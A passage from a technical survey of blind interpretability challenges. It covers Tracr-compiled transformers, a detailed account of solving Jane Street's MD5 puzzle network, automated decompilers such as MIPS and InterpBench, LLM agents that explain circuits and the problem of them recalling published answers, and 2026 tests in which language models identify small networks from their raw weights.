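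The first full round used networks with 32 layers, and formulas alone did not win it. According to jamesrahenry, a security engineer who came 133rd out of 311, the most accurate published methods ran the network on chosen inputs. One team calculated that even a perfect version of the standard formula method would have finished only about fifth. In nearly all the final write-ups, entrants disclosed that language-model agents had run most of the experiments under human direction, and one entrant, who wrote an 82-page report, never opened a code editor.

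These results don't carry over directly to AlgZoo, because a random network has no learned algorithm to find. *A Mike's-Eye View* says the missing step is to identify the structure that training adds and use it in an estimate. ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this, and the post says continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

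## Networks compiled by hand from a known program

Goldstein and ARC's researchers built networks by hand to test their ideas about trained ones. A challenge's author can also build the puzzle network by hand.

Setting weights by hand is slow. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) automated it with *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. They meant compiled networks to serve as known examples for testing interpretability methods, and they compare working without such examples to inventing a microscope lens without being able to point it at a familiar shape.

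### From three lines of code to weights

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a small language from Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav's *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) whose instructions correspond to operations a transformer can perform. An elementwise instruction makes the same calculation at every position, as an MLP does. A "select" instruction marks which positions each position should read, and an "aggregate" instruction averages the values there. An attention head performs these two steps together.

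One of the examples has three lines. It calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

1. Set is_x to 1 wherever the token is x, and to 0 elsewhere.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average is_x over the selected positions.

| Token | is_x | Values averaged | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
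| c | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

Tracr first works out which instructions depend on which, and lists every value that each variable could take. It then translates each instruction separately into a ready-made MLP block or attention head, and assigns the pieces to layers. Each variable gets its own coordinates in the residual stream, which nothing else uses. The example needs 14 coordinates, with 12 for the input, one for is_x and one for the output. Finally, Tracr fills in the weight matrices. In the example, line 1 becomes an MLP, and lines 2 and 3 become one attention head in the next layer.

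The head has to average the selected positions equally and ignore the rest. Tracr does this by giving selected positions a score of 100 by default and all others 0. Attention proportions grow exponentially with the scores, so the unselected positions get practically nothing and the selected ones share the attention equally. In heads that may have no selected positions, a start token at the beginning of the input gets a score of 50, so it receives all the attention if every other score is 0 and almost none if any is 100.

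Even a compiled network doesn't contain its source program word for word. Line 1 compares each token with x, but the MLP that replaces it is a lookup table that maps x to 1 and every other token to 0. Tracr also merges consecutive elementwise instructions, so the weights don't show whether the programmer wrote one step or two. As with Casper's number network, some of the code can't be recovered even though the mechanism is certain.

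The certainty also disappears quickly once gradient descent is involved. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer coordinates. They trained only the compression matrix, froze all other weights, and penalised any departure from the original network's output at each layer. The x-counting network's residual stream shrank from 14 coordinates to 6 with almost no loss.

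A network that sorts lists also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers no longer matched the original's. The compiled version works out where each number belongs in the sorted list and records that place with a separate coordinate for each possible place. The squeezed version seems to record it as a single quantity. So gradient descent changed part of the mechanism even though the training penalised such changes, and the source program stopped being an exact answer sheet. (*InterpBench* (2024) takes another route to realism, training networks to follow the circuits that Tracr produces.)

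### A puzzle with no question

In early 2025 the trading firm Jane Street published a much larger handmade network with a fictional backstory, in which a hiker found a pile of tensors (tables of numbers) under a neolithic burial mound and a "neural plumber" joined them together. Jane Street asked readers to write in if they figured out what the network did, and suggested starting with the last two layers. It gave one example, in which the input "vegetable dog" produced the output 0.

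Almost every other input gives 0 too, so a solver could run the network on many inputs and learn nothing. The designers had also made sure that nobody could use gradients to work back from a nonzero output to an input. They weren't certain that anyone would solve the challenge.

Jane Street later described how one solver, a final-year university student named Alex, approached the puzzle. He plotted the last layer and saw that its weights were all whole numbers. Training would hardly ever produce such weights, so he concluded that somebody must have designed the network.

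The last layer takes 48 values and produces one. Sixteen of its weights are 1, the next sixteen are −2, and the last sixteen are 1. The 48 neurons that feed it are three copies of the same sixteen, except that their biases differ by 1 from copy to copy. Alex concluded that the two layers check whether 16 bytes (whole numbers from 0 to 255) equal 16 stored ones. For a byte v and its stored value x, they compute:

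ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 × ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

Suppose x is 100:

| v | ReLU(v − 101) | ReLU(v − 100) | ReLU(v − 99) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 − 2 + 2 = 0 |
| 105 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 − 10 + 6 = 0 |

If v is below x, all three terms are zero. If v exceeds x by d, the terms are d − 1, −2d and d + 1, which sum to zero. The result is 1 when the bytes are equal and 0 otherwise.

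The last layer adds up the 16 results and a bias of −15. If all 16 bytes match, the total is 1. With 15 matches it is 0, and with fewer it is negative, which a final ReLU turns into 0. An input with 15 correct bytes therefore produces the same output as one with none.

Alex could now read the 16 target bytes straight from the biases. He still didn't know what the other layers did, or which input would make them produce those bytes.

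### Solving for the input

After hours of tracing connections by hand, Alex converted the whole network into an integer program, in which a general-purpose solver searches for whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear conditions. ReLU is not linear, but one extra variable per neuron can record whether its input is negative. The solver kept running without finding a solution.

He then tried to shrink the problem. In about 1,500 of the layers, 80% of the neurons only copied a value from the layer before. The network has no residual stream, so a value has to be copied through each layer until a later one uses it. Alex deleted the copies and connected each value directly to the neurons that used it. This doesn't change the network's output, because a value that has passed through one ReLU is never negative, so a second ReLU leaves it unchanged. He also merged neurons with identical inputs and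 removed ReLUs that could never receive a negative number. Repeating these steps cut the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish.

Alex next worked out, layer by layer, the largest value each neuron could reach. For example, if a and b are both 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) can only be 0 or 1. Many neurons had a similarly small range, so he could switch to a SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. He gave it one variable for each value that each neuron could take, about 200,000 in all. After a day the solver had reduced these to 20,000, but it got no further.

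### Thinking about the puzzle-maker

Alex then considered what sort of network a person would build for a puzzle, given that it had to be solvable. A SAT solver could probably have handled random weights, so someone had presumably chosen the unsolved part for being hard to run backwards. The obvious candidate was a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length. Computing the string is easy, but finding a message that produces a given string is practically impossible.

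The layer widths seemed to fit, since they formed a pattern of 48 layers that repeated exactly 32 times. Alex asked ChatGPT which common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation and got the answer that nearly all of them do. He then ran some text through the network and compared the values at the second-to-last layer with the outputs of several hash functions. They matched only the output of MD5, a hash function from the early 1990s.

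The count of 32 was weak evidence for MD5, because MD5 has 64 steps and 32 repeats of 48 layers make only 1,536 layers, well short of the total. Comparing outputs settled the matter. An unrelated function would match all 16 bytes of MD5's output for a given input about once in 2^128 tries, so one match is close to proof that the network computes MD5 for inputs of that kind. It proves nothing about other kinds of input, and Alex knew he had not proved that the network always computes MD5.

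MD5 keeps four 32-bit numbers and updates one of them at each step, mixing in four characters of the message and a fixed constant. Most of the operations are easy to build from ReLUs. For bits a and b, ReLU(a + b − 1) is AND, ReLU(1 − a) is NOT, and XOR takes two neurons, as in networks A and B. Rotating a number's bits only requires different wiring. Addition is harder because a carry can run through all 32 places. Jane Street's designers needed about 20 layers for an adder that handles the carries in parallel, which helps explain the network's depth.

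The choice of function also explains why the solvers stalled. Zaikin (2022), in *Inverting Cryptographic Hash Functions via Cube-and-Conquer*, used SAT solvers to find messages for given MD5 hashes, but succeeded only for a version cut down to 28 of the 64 steps. Other researchers had reached 28 steps ten years earlier. Zaikin calls inverting the full function "still not realistic". People can construct two messages with the same MD5 hash, but this well-known weakness doesn't help when somebody else has already chosen the hash.

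### A bug that nobody had planned

Alex could guess messages, hash them and compare the results with the target, but he had already tried this with the 10,000 most popular English words and found no match. He then noticed that the network's output didn't match MD5's when the input was longer than 32 characters. He thought the designers might have planted a weakness, and spent two days looking for it.

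Alex had Google's Gemini model write a version of MD5 and recorded the values of its variables during a run. He then searched each block of the network for neurons with the same values. Some groups of neurons matched MD5's variables bit for bit, while others held intermediate results. Using these matches, he could follow a long input through the blocks until the network and MD5 diverged.

The fault was in the first seven layers. MD5 hashes a message together with its length in bits, which it stores across several bytes. A 48-character message has 384 bits. Since 384 is 128 + 256, the length bytes should be 128, 1, 0, 0, but the network stored 384, 0, 0, 0, and 384 is too big for a byte. When a later part of the network converted this to binary, it set the seven higher bits to 1, which accounts for 254, and left the remaining 130 in the lowest bit, which should be only 0 or 1.

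Alex worked out how to modify MD5 so that it made the same mistakes, but the modified function looked just as hard to reverse. He wrote to Jane Street about what he had found and learned that the bug was an accident. The designers had meant solvers to guess the message, which was two lower-case English words separated by a space, like "vegetable dog". They had left small hints about this format in the puzzle's text and code. Alex found the message using a longer list of words.

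The work on the bug didn't contribute to the answer, but it is the most thorough mechanistic interpretability in the story. It depended on already knowing the algorithm, because Alex took the variables he searched for from a working copy of MD5. Méloux and colleagues describe this as the "what-then-where" approach.

The bug also shows that designers can be wrong about what their compiled network computes. Jane Street's designers believed that their network computed MD5. It accepts inputs of up to 55 characters, but for those longer than 32 it computes something else. Anyone grading solutions against the intended program would have marked "MD5" as correct and Alex's more accurate version as a mistake.

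### Reading and recognising

Alex learned from the weights that somebody had designed the network, that it compares 16 bytes with a fixed target, what the target is, and that much of the middle repeats one pattern. He had to guess that the middle was a hash function by imagining what a puzzle-maker would do, and he confirmed the guess by running the network. He learned the form of the message from the designers' hints.

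The structure held more clues than he seems to have used. MD5's output is 16 bytes long, while the newer hash functions SHA-1 and SHA-256 produce 20 and 32 bytes. The 55 inputs are another clue, because MD5 works on blocks of 64 bytes and each message needs at least one byte of padding and eight bytes for its length, which leaves room for at most 55 bytes of message in one block. Neither clue rules out MD5's predecessor MD4, but together they shorten the list of candidates considerably.

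A second solver, who took about a week, got further by reading the network. This solver counted 64 repeated sections of 84 layers, each processing four characters, and recognised additions, XORs, constants and shifts. The number of sections is correct for MD5, and 64 × 84 is 5,376, about the size of the network if the ReLUs count as layers. But the solver mistook the function for a deliberately weakened cipher and spent around five days trying to reverse it. ChatGPT suggested the right hash function after the solver described the structure to it, and the solver then checked that the outputs matched.

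Both solvers recognised MD5 from a list of known functions with a chatbot's help, although the second had already worked out most of its parts. MD5's constants are published, so looking up one of them would have identified it. If Jane Street had invented a new hash function, a solver could not have looked it up and would have had to reconstruct its steps from the weights. The second solver's notes suggest that this would have been possible but laborious.

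In a third account, *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network*, Nunes (2026) read the target from the last two layers, tried some phrases and had the answer in about 1.2 seconds. The answer was "bitter lesson", after an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton, who argues that general methods with a lot of computing power beat methods built on human knowledge. Nunes points out that finding it never required the other 2,719 layers.

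That is true only for someone who already knows that those layers compute MD5, and nothing in the last two says so. Nunes also took the phrases from Sutton's essay, and the first one on the list was correct, which suggests that Nunes already suspected the answer. The write-up came more than a year after the puzzle and is better evidence about the network than about how hard it was to solve. (It prints the target hash in two versions that differ by one digit, so the more convincing check is that the network outputs 1 for "bitter lesson".)

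Nunes dates the puzzle to February 2026, but the network is almost certainly the same one that Jane Street describes. Nunes's file was called model_3_11.pt, and PromptLayer's *2025-03-10* (2025) lists a Jane Street repository of that name containing both this file, for Python 3.11 and later, and model.pt, for older versions. Nunes counts 2,721 linear layers where Jane Street gives about 2,500, presumably a round figure, and the last layer has the same weights and bias. Nunes reports an output of −15 for "vegetable dog" instead of 0, but left out the ReLU after the last layer, which would turn −15 into 0. Jane Street's next puzzle is a different exercise, in which solvers put a network's jumbled layers back in order.

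### Easier than trained weights, until the hash

Compiled weights are easier to reverse-engineer mainly because a solver can simplify them without losing any information about the network. Alex removed more than 95% of the nodes from his problem, and what remained still described the network exactly. In a trained network, a neuron that roughly copies a value might multiply it by 0.97 and add small amounts of several other values. Treating it as an exact copy introduces an error, and such errors build up, as they did when ARC's researchers rounded weights in their 432-parameter network.

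Each part of a compiled network also tends to have a single function. Anyone who knows the program behind a Tracr network can label every coordinate of its residual stream, and even someone who doesn't know it would see separate quantities in separate places. A trained network usually spreads each quantity over many coordinates and uses the same coordinates for other quantities. Lindner and colleagues note that rotating a compiled network's coordinates would hide this layout, and that compressing the network would hide it better. Hiding the layout would not remove another difference they mention, which is that RASP's attention is all-or-nothing, while circuits in real language models often consist of parts that make some tokens a little more likely and others a little less.

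They treat success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar", since a method might succeed only by exploiting their tidy layout. Failure isn't conclusive either, because a method could depend on features that only trained networks have.

A hash function makes it harder to find the input that a compiled network accepts. Solvers often make progress on a trained network through partial success, as Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did when they judged wrong guesses about the digit rule by how close they came. This doesn't work with MD5, because changing a single character of the message scrambles the whole hash. Without the final ReLU, Jane Street's network would output how many of the 16 bytes match, and about 6% of wrong messages would match at least one by chance, but those messages would be no closer to the right one than any others.

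Understanding the network doesn't remove this obstacle. It did speed up guessing, because computing MD5 directly is around a thousand times faster than running the network, and that was enough for a message of two English words. If Jane Street had used a long string of random characters instead, Alex could have explained every layer and still never found an input that makes the network output 1.

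## Automated solvers tested on hidden programs

People did most of the work in the challenges so far, even when they used software or asked a chatbot for help. Some researchers have tried to automate the whole job with software that takes in a network and produces a program or an explanation. They can then score the result against an answer withheld from the software.

### From a recurrent network to Python

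Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, introduced an early system of this kind, called MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis). MIPS starts from examples of a task, with no description of it, and writes Python code without help from a person or a language model. Unlike the solvers in Casper's challenges, it trains the network itself:

1. It looks for the smallest recurrent network that gets every test example right, trying five random starting points for each size.
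2. It simplifies the weights by rewriting the hidden state in more convenient coordinates and rounding any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It converts the hidden state to integers or bits.
4. It lists how each state and input determine the next state and the output, searches for short formulas that reproduce these lists, and puts the formulas into a Python template.

Step 3 works because the hidden states often fall into tight clusters. Suppose one hidden neuron only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. These equal 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, so MIPS can replace them with those four integers. Four clusters might instead stand for two bits. In that case, MIPS tries all 24 ways of matching clusters to pairs of bits and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

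A network that adds binary numbers had four such clusters. In the program that MIPS extracted, one bit is the output and the other is the carry. The new output is the XOR of the old carry and the two digits, and the new carry is 1 if those three add up to more than 1. For 3 + 1, which is 11 + 01 in binary, the program works like this:

| Column | Old carry | Digit of 3 | Digit of 1 | Output | New carry |
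|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Twos | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 100, which is binary for 4. This method is called a ripple-carry adder. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that the extracted program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

The simplification in step 2 makes the code much more readable. For a network that adds the last five numbers, the unsimplified code is full of constants such as 198 and 483, while the simplified code stores the last five numbers and adds them.

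### Where MIPS failed

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks and counted a task as solved only if the program was 100% accurate. MIPS solved 32 tasks, including 13 that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo did not. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30, including 11 that MIPS did not, and neither solved the remaining 19. Michaud and colleagues had already dropped every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so whenever MIPS failed, it had failed to extract an algorithm from a network that worked.

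MIPS could keep a running total modulo 3 but not modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8. It could add in binary but not in any base from 3 to 7. It also failed on division by 3, 5 and 7, on palindromes and balanced parentheses, and on the largest, smallest or most common number so far.

One common cause of failure was noise. If the clusters are slightly blurred, a few entries in the lists come out wrong, and no short formula fits a list with mistakes. A person could sometimes still see the formula in such a list. The other main cause was that some networks store a continuous quantity, which has no clusters to number. This is why MIPS failed on the task of finding the most common number.

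The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo doesn't show which method is better. GPT-4 Turbo received one list of ten inputs and their outputs and had three attempts, while MIPS's networks trained for at least 10,000 steps on batches of 4,096 examples. Michaud and colleagues only wanted to know whether MIPS could solve some tasks that a language model could not, and they point out that language models can write much more complicated programs than any in this test.

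GPT-4 Turbo found almost half of the rules from examples alone, without access to a network.

### Decompiling transformers

For transformers, one approach is to train a second network to translate weights into code. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled them with Tracr. They adapted the design of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, to translate weight matrices into RASP.

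On 1,000 new programs, the decompiler reproduced the source program exactly for 26%, and for 73% its program behaved identically to the source on all the test inputs. In one pair whose code differed, one program takes the absolute value of a count and the other replaces negative values with zero. The two are equivalent because a count is never negative.

The 73% figure probably overstates how well the method works. About 60% of the random programs behaved the same as another program in the dataset, so the decompiler had probably been trained on many of the functions it was tested on. It also had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiled, and Thurnherr and Riesen tested it only on compiled networks.

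In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) worked with transformers trained in the ordinary way. Their method first translates the whole network into a program in a version of RASP, with a separate variable for every route information can take through the attention heads. The translation is exact if the network's normalisation steps, which rescale the residual stream, behave like fixed linear operations. A transformer with four layers of four heads becomes a program of about 16.2 million lines, although the software works in stages and never has to write them all out.

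The software then removes whatever it can without changing the answers much. Where possible, it replaces the remaining weight tables with standard operations from a library, such as "attend to the same token". For a network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the 16.2 million lines shrank to three. The program for a one-layer network that does the same task shrank from 56 lines to an equivalent three.

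Another short program checks brackets nested up to four deep and lists which symbols may come next. It averages over all the tokens so far to get the proportions of start tokens, opening brackets and closing brackets. There is only one start token, so the network uses its proportion as the value of one token. After "(()", the proportions are 1/4, 2/4 and 1/4. Opening brackets exceed closing ones by 1/4, so one bracket is still open. Since the limit is four, another bracket may open. The open bracket may also close, but the string cannot end until it does.

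Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program's output matched the network's exactly on at least 90% of inputs.

| Type of task | Networks that still worked on long inputs | Of these, decompiled | Networks that did not | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
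| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

For each task, they trained many networks and kept the one that did best on long inputs, so the success rate for ordinary networks would be lower. When they trained ten networks from different random starts for each of the eight algorithms in the first row, they could decompile 56 of the 80.

These results partly support Casper's suspicion that networks often interpolate instead of learning a program. Six networks were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but did badly on long ones. The method failed on three of the six, even when the program only had to match the network on the short inputs. But many other networks contained a short program, and these were the ones that kept working on inputs longer than those they had trained on.

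The test was only partly blind. The software doesn't use a description of the task, but Huang and colleagues wrote its library of operations and read the remaining tables themselves when nothing in the library fitted. They also had no source program to compare with, so their scores measure agreement with the network.

A third option is to build a network that is easy to decompile. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer in which each attention head learns to copy a single value, each small MLP usually takes two numbers, and every result gets its own place in the residual stream. Software can then fit a formula to each MLP separately. The extracted code was fully accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, mostly from MIPS's benchmark, compared with 21 for MIPS. The researchers had left out tasks such as palindromes, whose rules their formula search cannot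 express. Their method also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot handle.

For XOR, the extracted code simplifies to a + b − 2ab, which differs from the methods used by networks A and B. The design also affects which algorithm the network learns. A network trained to find the larger of two numbers normally used an MLP to calculate it, but when Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, the network learned to locate the larger number with attention and copy it. Success with this design is therefore weak evidence that anyone could decompile an ordinary transformer.

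### Natural-looking weights with a known circuit

To mark an automated solver, researchers want a network with a known mechanism and realistic weights. Compiled networks have the first but not the second. *InterpBench* tries to provide both by training a new network to imitate the inner workings of a compiled one. Each part of the compiled network gets a partner in the new network, which also has spare attention heads with no partner. Training then rewards three things:

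- The new network gives the right output on ordinary inputs.
- If a part with a partner takes its activity from another input, the output changes exactly as it does when the same swap happens in the compiled network.
- If a spare part takes its activity from another input, the output stays the same.

In the network compiled from Tracr's x-counting program, the MLP produces 0, 1, 0 on the input c, x, a, and the network outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. On the input x, x, a, the MLP produces 1, 1, 0. If these values replace the original ones while the network processes c, x, a, the attention head averages them and outputs 1, 1 and 2/3. The new network must also output 1, 1 and 2/3 when the same swap is made in its own MLP.

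An earlier training method lacked the third condition, and spare parts of the network sometimes carried out some of the computation. With the condition added, the 16 networks in the main evaluation, from a collection of 86, passed every swapping test on held-out inputs. Their weights were also distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks.

The answer key covers only whole attention heads and MLPs, not how the weights inside them work. Training forced the mechanism on the network, so a solver that succeeds here might still fail on a mechanism that gradient descent produced without that constraint. The method also doesn't work for every program. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30 more programs. In 21 cases the trained network failed to reproduce the program's behaviour, and one program took too long to compile, which left eight.

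Networks with known circuits are also useful for checking the scores researchers usually rely on. One common score, faithfulness, measures how well a network still works when only the proposed circuit is left intact. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that a worse circuit can score higher than a better one. On a task about documenting code, the reference circuit, which researchers had worked out by hand, kept 34% of the full model's answers. Circuits of the same size from two automatic search methods kept 36% and 37% on average, so scoring higher than the reference circuit doesn't mean that a method has found that circuit.

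### An agent that explains circuits

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 of InterpBench's networks to test language model agents, which can run code and decide what to do next. They call the test AgenticInterpBench.

The agent gets a network it can run, example inputs with their correct outputs, and a list of the heads and MLPs that make up the circuit, so it doesn't have to find them itself. It doesn't get the source program or a description of the task. It has to give each part one of five role labels (indicator, aggregator, router, mapper or combiner), describe what the part does, and say what task the whole network performs. The circuits have 163 parts in total, about two per circuit.

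Khan and colleagues built an agent called HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), which studies one part at a time:

1. It writes and runs code to observe the part's activity.
2. It proposes a hypothesis about what the part does.
3. It tests the hypothesis by ablating the part or swapping its activity, and decides whether the result supports it. If not, the agent goes back to step 2, for up to three rounds.

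In the network that calculates the fraction of x's, for example, an agent observed that the MLP's activity had a different overall size for x than for other tokens, and guessed that the MLP detects x. When it swapped the activity between x's and other tokens, the outputs changed as if the tokens themselves had changed. HyVE receives the five labels only after it has finished with all the parts.

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models:

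| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of part descriptions (out of 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Two language models marked the descriptions, and the lower mark counted. Their marks agreed well with those of human judges on a sample.

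The agents' hypotheses usually fitted what they had observed, at least with the three stronger models, but the agents had trouble testing them. On a sample of 17 parts, human judges thought GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but about half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests often checked only part of the hypothesis.

### How much the agent could guess

The 79% for role labels is less impressive than it looks. The circuits contain 43 attention heads and 120 MLPs. They also contain 43 components labeled aggregator or router and 120 with one of the other three labels, which suggests that every head is an aggregator or router and every MLP has one of the other three labels. If so, labeling every head an aggregator and every MLP a mapper would score 64% without running anything. Qwen's 67% is barely higher.

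The task descriptions raise a different doubt, because an agent may be able to work out the task from the examples. One example in the benchmark turns 2, 4, 6 into 6, 12, 18. The rule might be to multiply by three or by the length of the list, and a second example with a list of a different length would show which. The main results don't include a run in which a model gets only the examples, so they don't show how much of the 83% came from looking inside the network.

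Two other results suggest that the examples help a lot. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing step, Gemini still described 69% of the tasks correctly. They also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. Using the same Claude model, it matched HyVE's score of about 77% on task descriptions, but it ran a causal test in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four it never loaded the network. HyVE was better at labelling and describing the parts, which is more relevant to mechanistic interpretability. Even the best part descriptions scored only 0.59, well short of a full account of the mechanism.

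Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, using a published circuit of ten parts that adds three numbers. They worked out reference descriptions of the parts with their own experiments. Human judges marked eight of Claude's ten descriptions as correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's, though ten parts is a small sample. Gemini had the best descriptions on the benchmark, but on Llama it often assumed that a part mattered because its activity was correlated with the answer. Jonas and Kording warned about the same mistake in their work on the microprocessor, and causal tests are supposed to catch it.

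### Reciting published circuits

Khan and colleagues left out InterpBench's two networks for indirect object identification (IOI) because a language model might recall the answer from its training data. In IOI, a model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers published a detailed account of how GPT-2 does this, and many later papers discuss it.

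Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that this worry is justified. They built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and asked it to explain the parts of six published circuits. Its explanations often matched the human ones, and the results looked competitive. But when they asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without letting it run any experiments, it listed the attention heads by layer and number and said what each one does. GPT-5, which marked the answers, also showed signs of remembering the circuit.

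Nobody would have noticed this from the agent's reports, because the agent never said it recognised the task, mostly used its own terms, and made mistakes. For a less famous circuit, which tracks what object is in each box, Claude didn't appear to remember the paper but guessed an algorithm close to the published one. Only a few kinds of behaviour have published circuits, so a good guess is often right.

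To test whether the agent used its experimental results, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with randomly shuffled ones. Its score hardly changed until the mixture was more than 70% shuffled, then fell sharply. The drop shows that the agent did use the results, since its score would have stayed high if it had relied only on memory. The score may have held steady at lower levels because the agent used memory to compensate for the shuffled results, or because it could still detect the real pattern in the mixture.

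Published answers can also be wrong or incomplete. One paper labelled an attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, as a "previous-token head". The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 pieces of text. It gave the previous token the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that disagreed with the paper would have lost marks.

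Haklay and colleagues recommend testing agents for reliance on memory and guessing, and they propose a score that doesn't need a human answer. An agent usually groups a circuit's heads by function. If two heads do the same thing, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model's output. They measured the effect of every swap and checked whether heads in the same group were more interchangeable than heads in different groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the human experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and random groups scored around −0.2 to −0.3. In four of the five circuits they tested this way, higher-scoring groupings tended to agree more with the experts.

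This score measures only how the heads are grouped, so an agent could get a perfect score while describing every group wrongly. Haklay and colleagues call their method a proof of concept.

Hidden programs deal with the problem more directly, provided they are hidden. InterpBench's programs and circuits have been online since 2024, so newer language models may have been trained on them too. Researchers could avoid this by generating new random programs for each test, as Thurnherr and Riesen did for their training data, although some of those programs might be impossible to retrain into natural-looking networks.

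## Language models that read raw weights

In November 2026, researchers began pasting the complete weights of small networks into a language model's prompt and asking it what each network did. In the strictest of these tests, the model is given only the weights and cannot run the network to test its guesses, unlike HyVE and similar agents.

Takehi and colleagues at MIT started what they call weight-space programming on 2 November, with a post about GPT-6 Astra. In this practice, a language model reads, edits or writes a network's weights by reasoning about them, without gradient descent. Only the reading tests resemble blind challenges.

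### What the prompt hid

In the best-known test, Astra received four networks that had learned to play Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. It had to name each game in a single reply, without tools. Willison compared the four prompts and found that only the weights differed, so the wording could not have revealed which game a network played (*Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, 2026).

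However, the prompt did label the input channels. Each network takes a ten-by-ten board encoded in five channels, so it has 500 inputs, each with 32 weights leading into the first hidden layer. These 16,000 weights make up 93% of the network's 17,253, and Astra could match each one to a square on the board and a channel label.

Astra named all four games. The other reading tests gave it different kinds of help, as a table in Honnibal (2026), *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, makes clear:

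| What Astra had to find | Size of network | Python | Running the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game a network plays | 17,000 weights | No | No | 4 of 4 |
| The shape a network draws | 24,000 | No | No | 3 of 3 |
| The language a text model learned, and its copying heads | 7.2 million | Yes | No | 3 of 3 |
| Which of two language models is sycophantic (flatters its users) | 270 million | Yes | No | Failed |
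| The same, with attention patterns | 270 million | Yes | Yes, on up to 16 texts | 3 of 3 |

Takehi and colleagues also had Astra repair a network that drove a simulated car and write game-playing networks from scratch, both without Python. Astra could use Python and run the network when it wrote a network to play the board game Go and when it improved the small language model Qwen3.5-0.8B at maths.

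*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) sorts these results by strength of evidence. The shapes are weak evidence because the last layer of a drawing network connects hidden neurons directly to pixels, so that layer's weights already look much like the picture. Choosing the right model in all three pairs, as Astra did once it could see attention patterns, happens by luck one time in eight. The best evidence that Astra read a mechanism comes from the text models, where it identified the attention heads that copy earlier text. Its list exactly matched the heads found by measurement in all three models. Astra found them by multiplying weight matrices, a method from Elhage and colleagues' transformer paper that the prompt didn't mention.

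Takehi and colleagues published the full logs, so others could check what Astra had received and reuse the prompts.

### Twelve out of twelve

Goworek and colleagues began a three-day replication the day after the post appeared. They gave each game network to Astra and to Claude Opus 5.5 three times, and each model named the game correctly in all 12 of its runs. On the shape-drawing networks, Astra was right in all nine runs and Opus 5.5 in eight of nine.

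As a control, they then shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix. This destroyed the arrangement but kept the prompt, the layer sizes and the set of values in each matrix, so any remaining success had to come from guessing. The performance of both models dropped to chance after the shuffle.

For weaker models, the control changes how the scores look:

| Model | Real weights | Shuffled weights |
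|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 (games) | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (games and shapes) | 11 of 28 (39%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B (games) | 50 of 132 (38%) | 17 of 116 (15%) |

DeepSeek and Qwen score nearly the same on real weights, but DeepSeek does about as well on shuffled weights, which have no structure to read. It answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%. Qwen seems to get some information from the weights, though not reliably.

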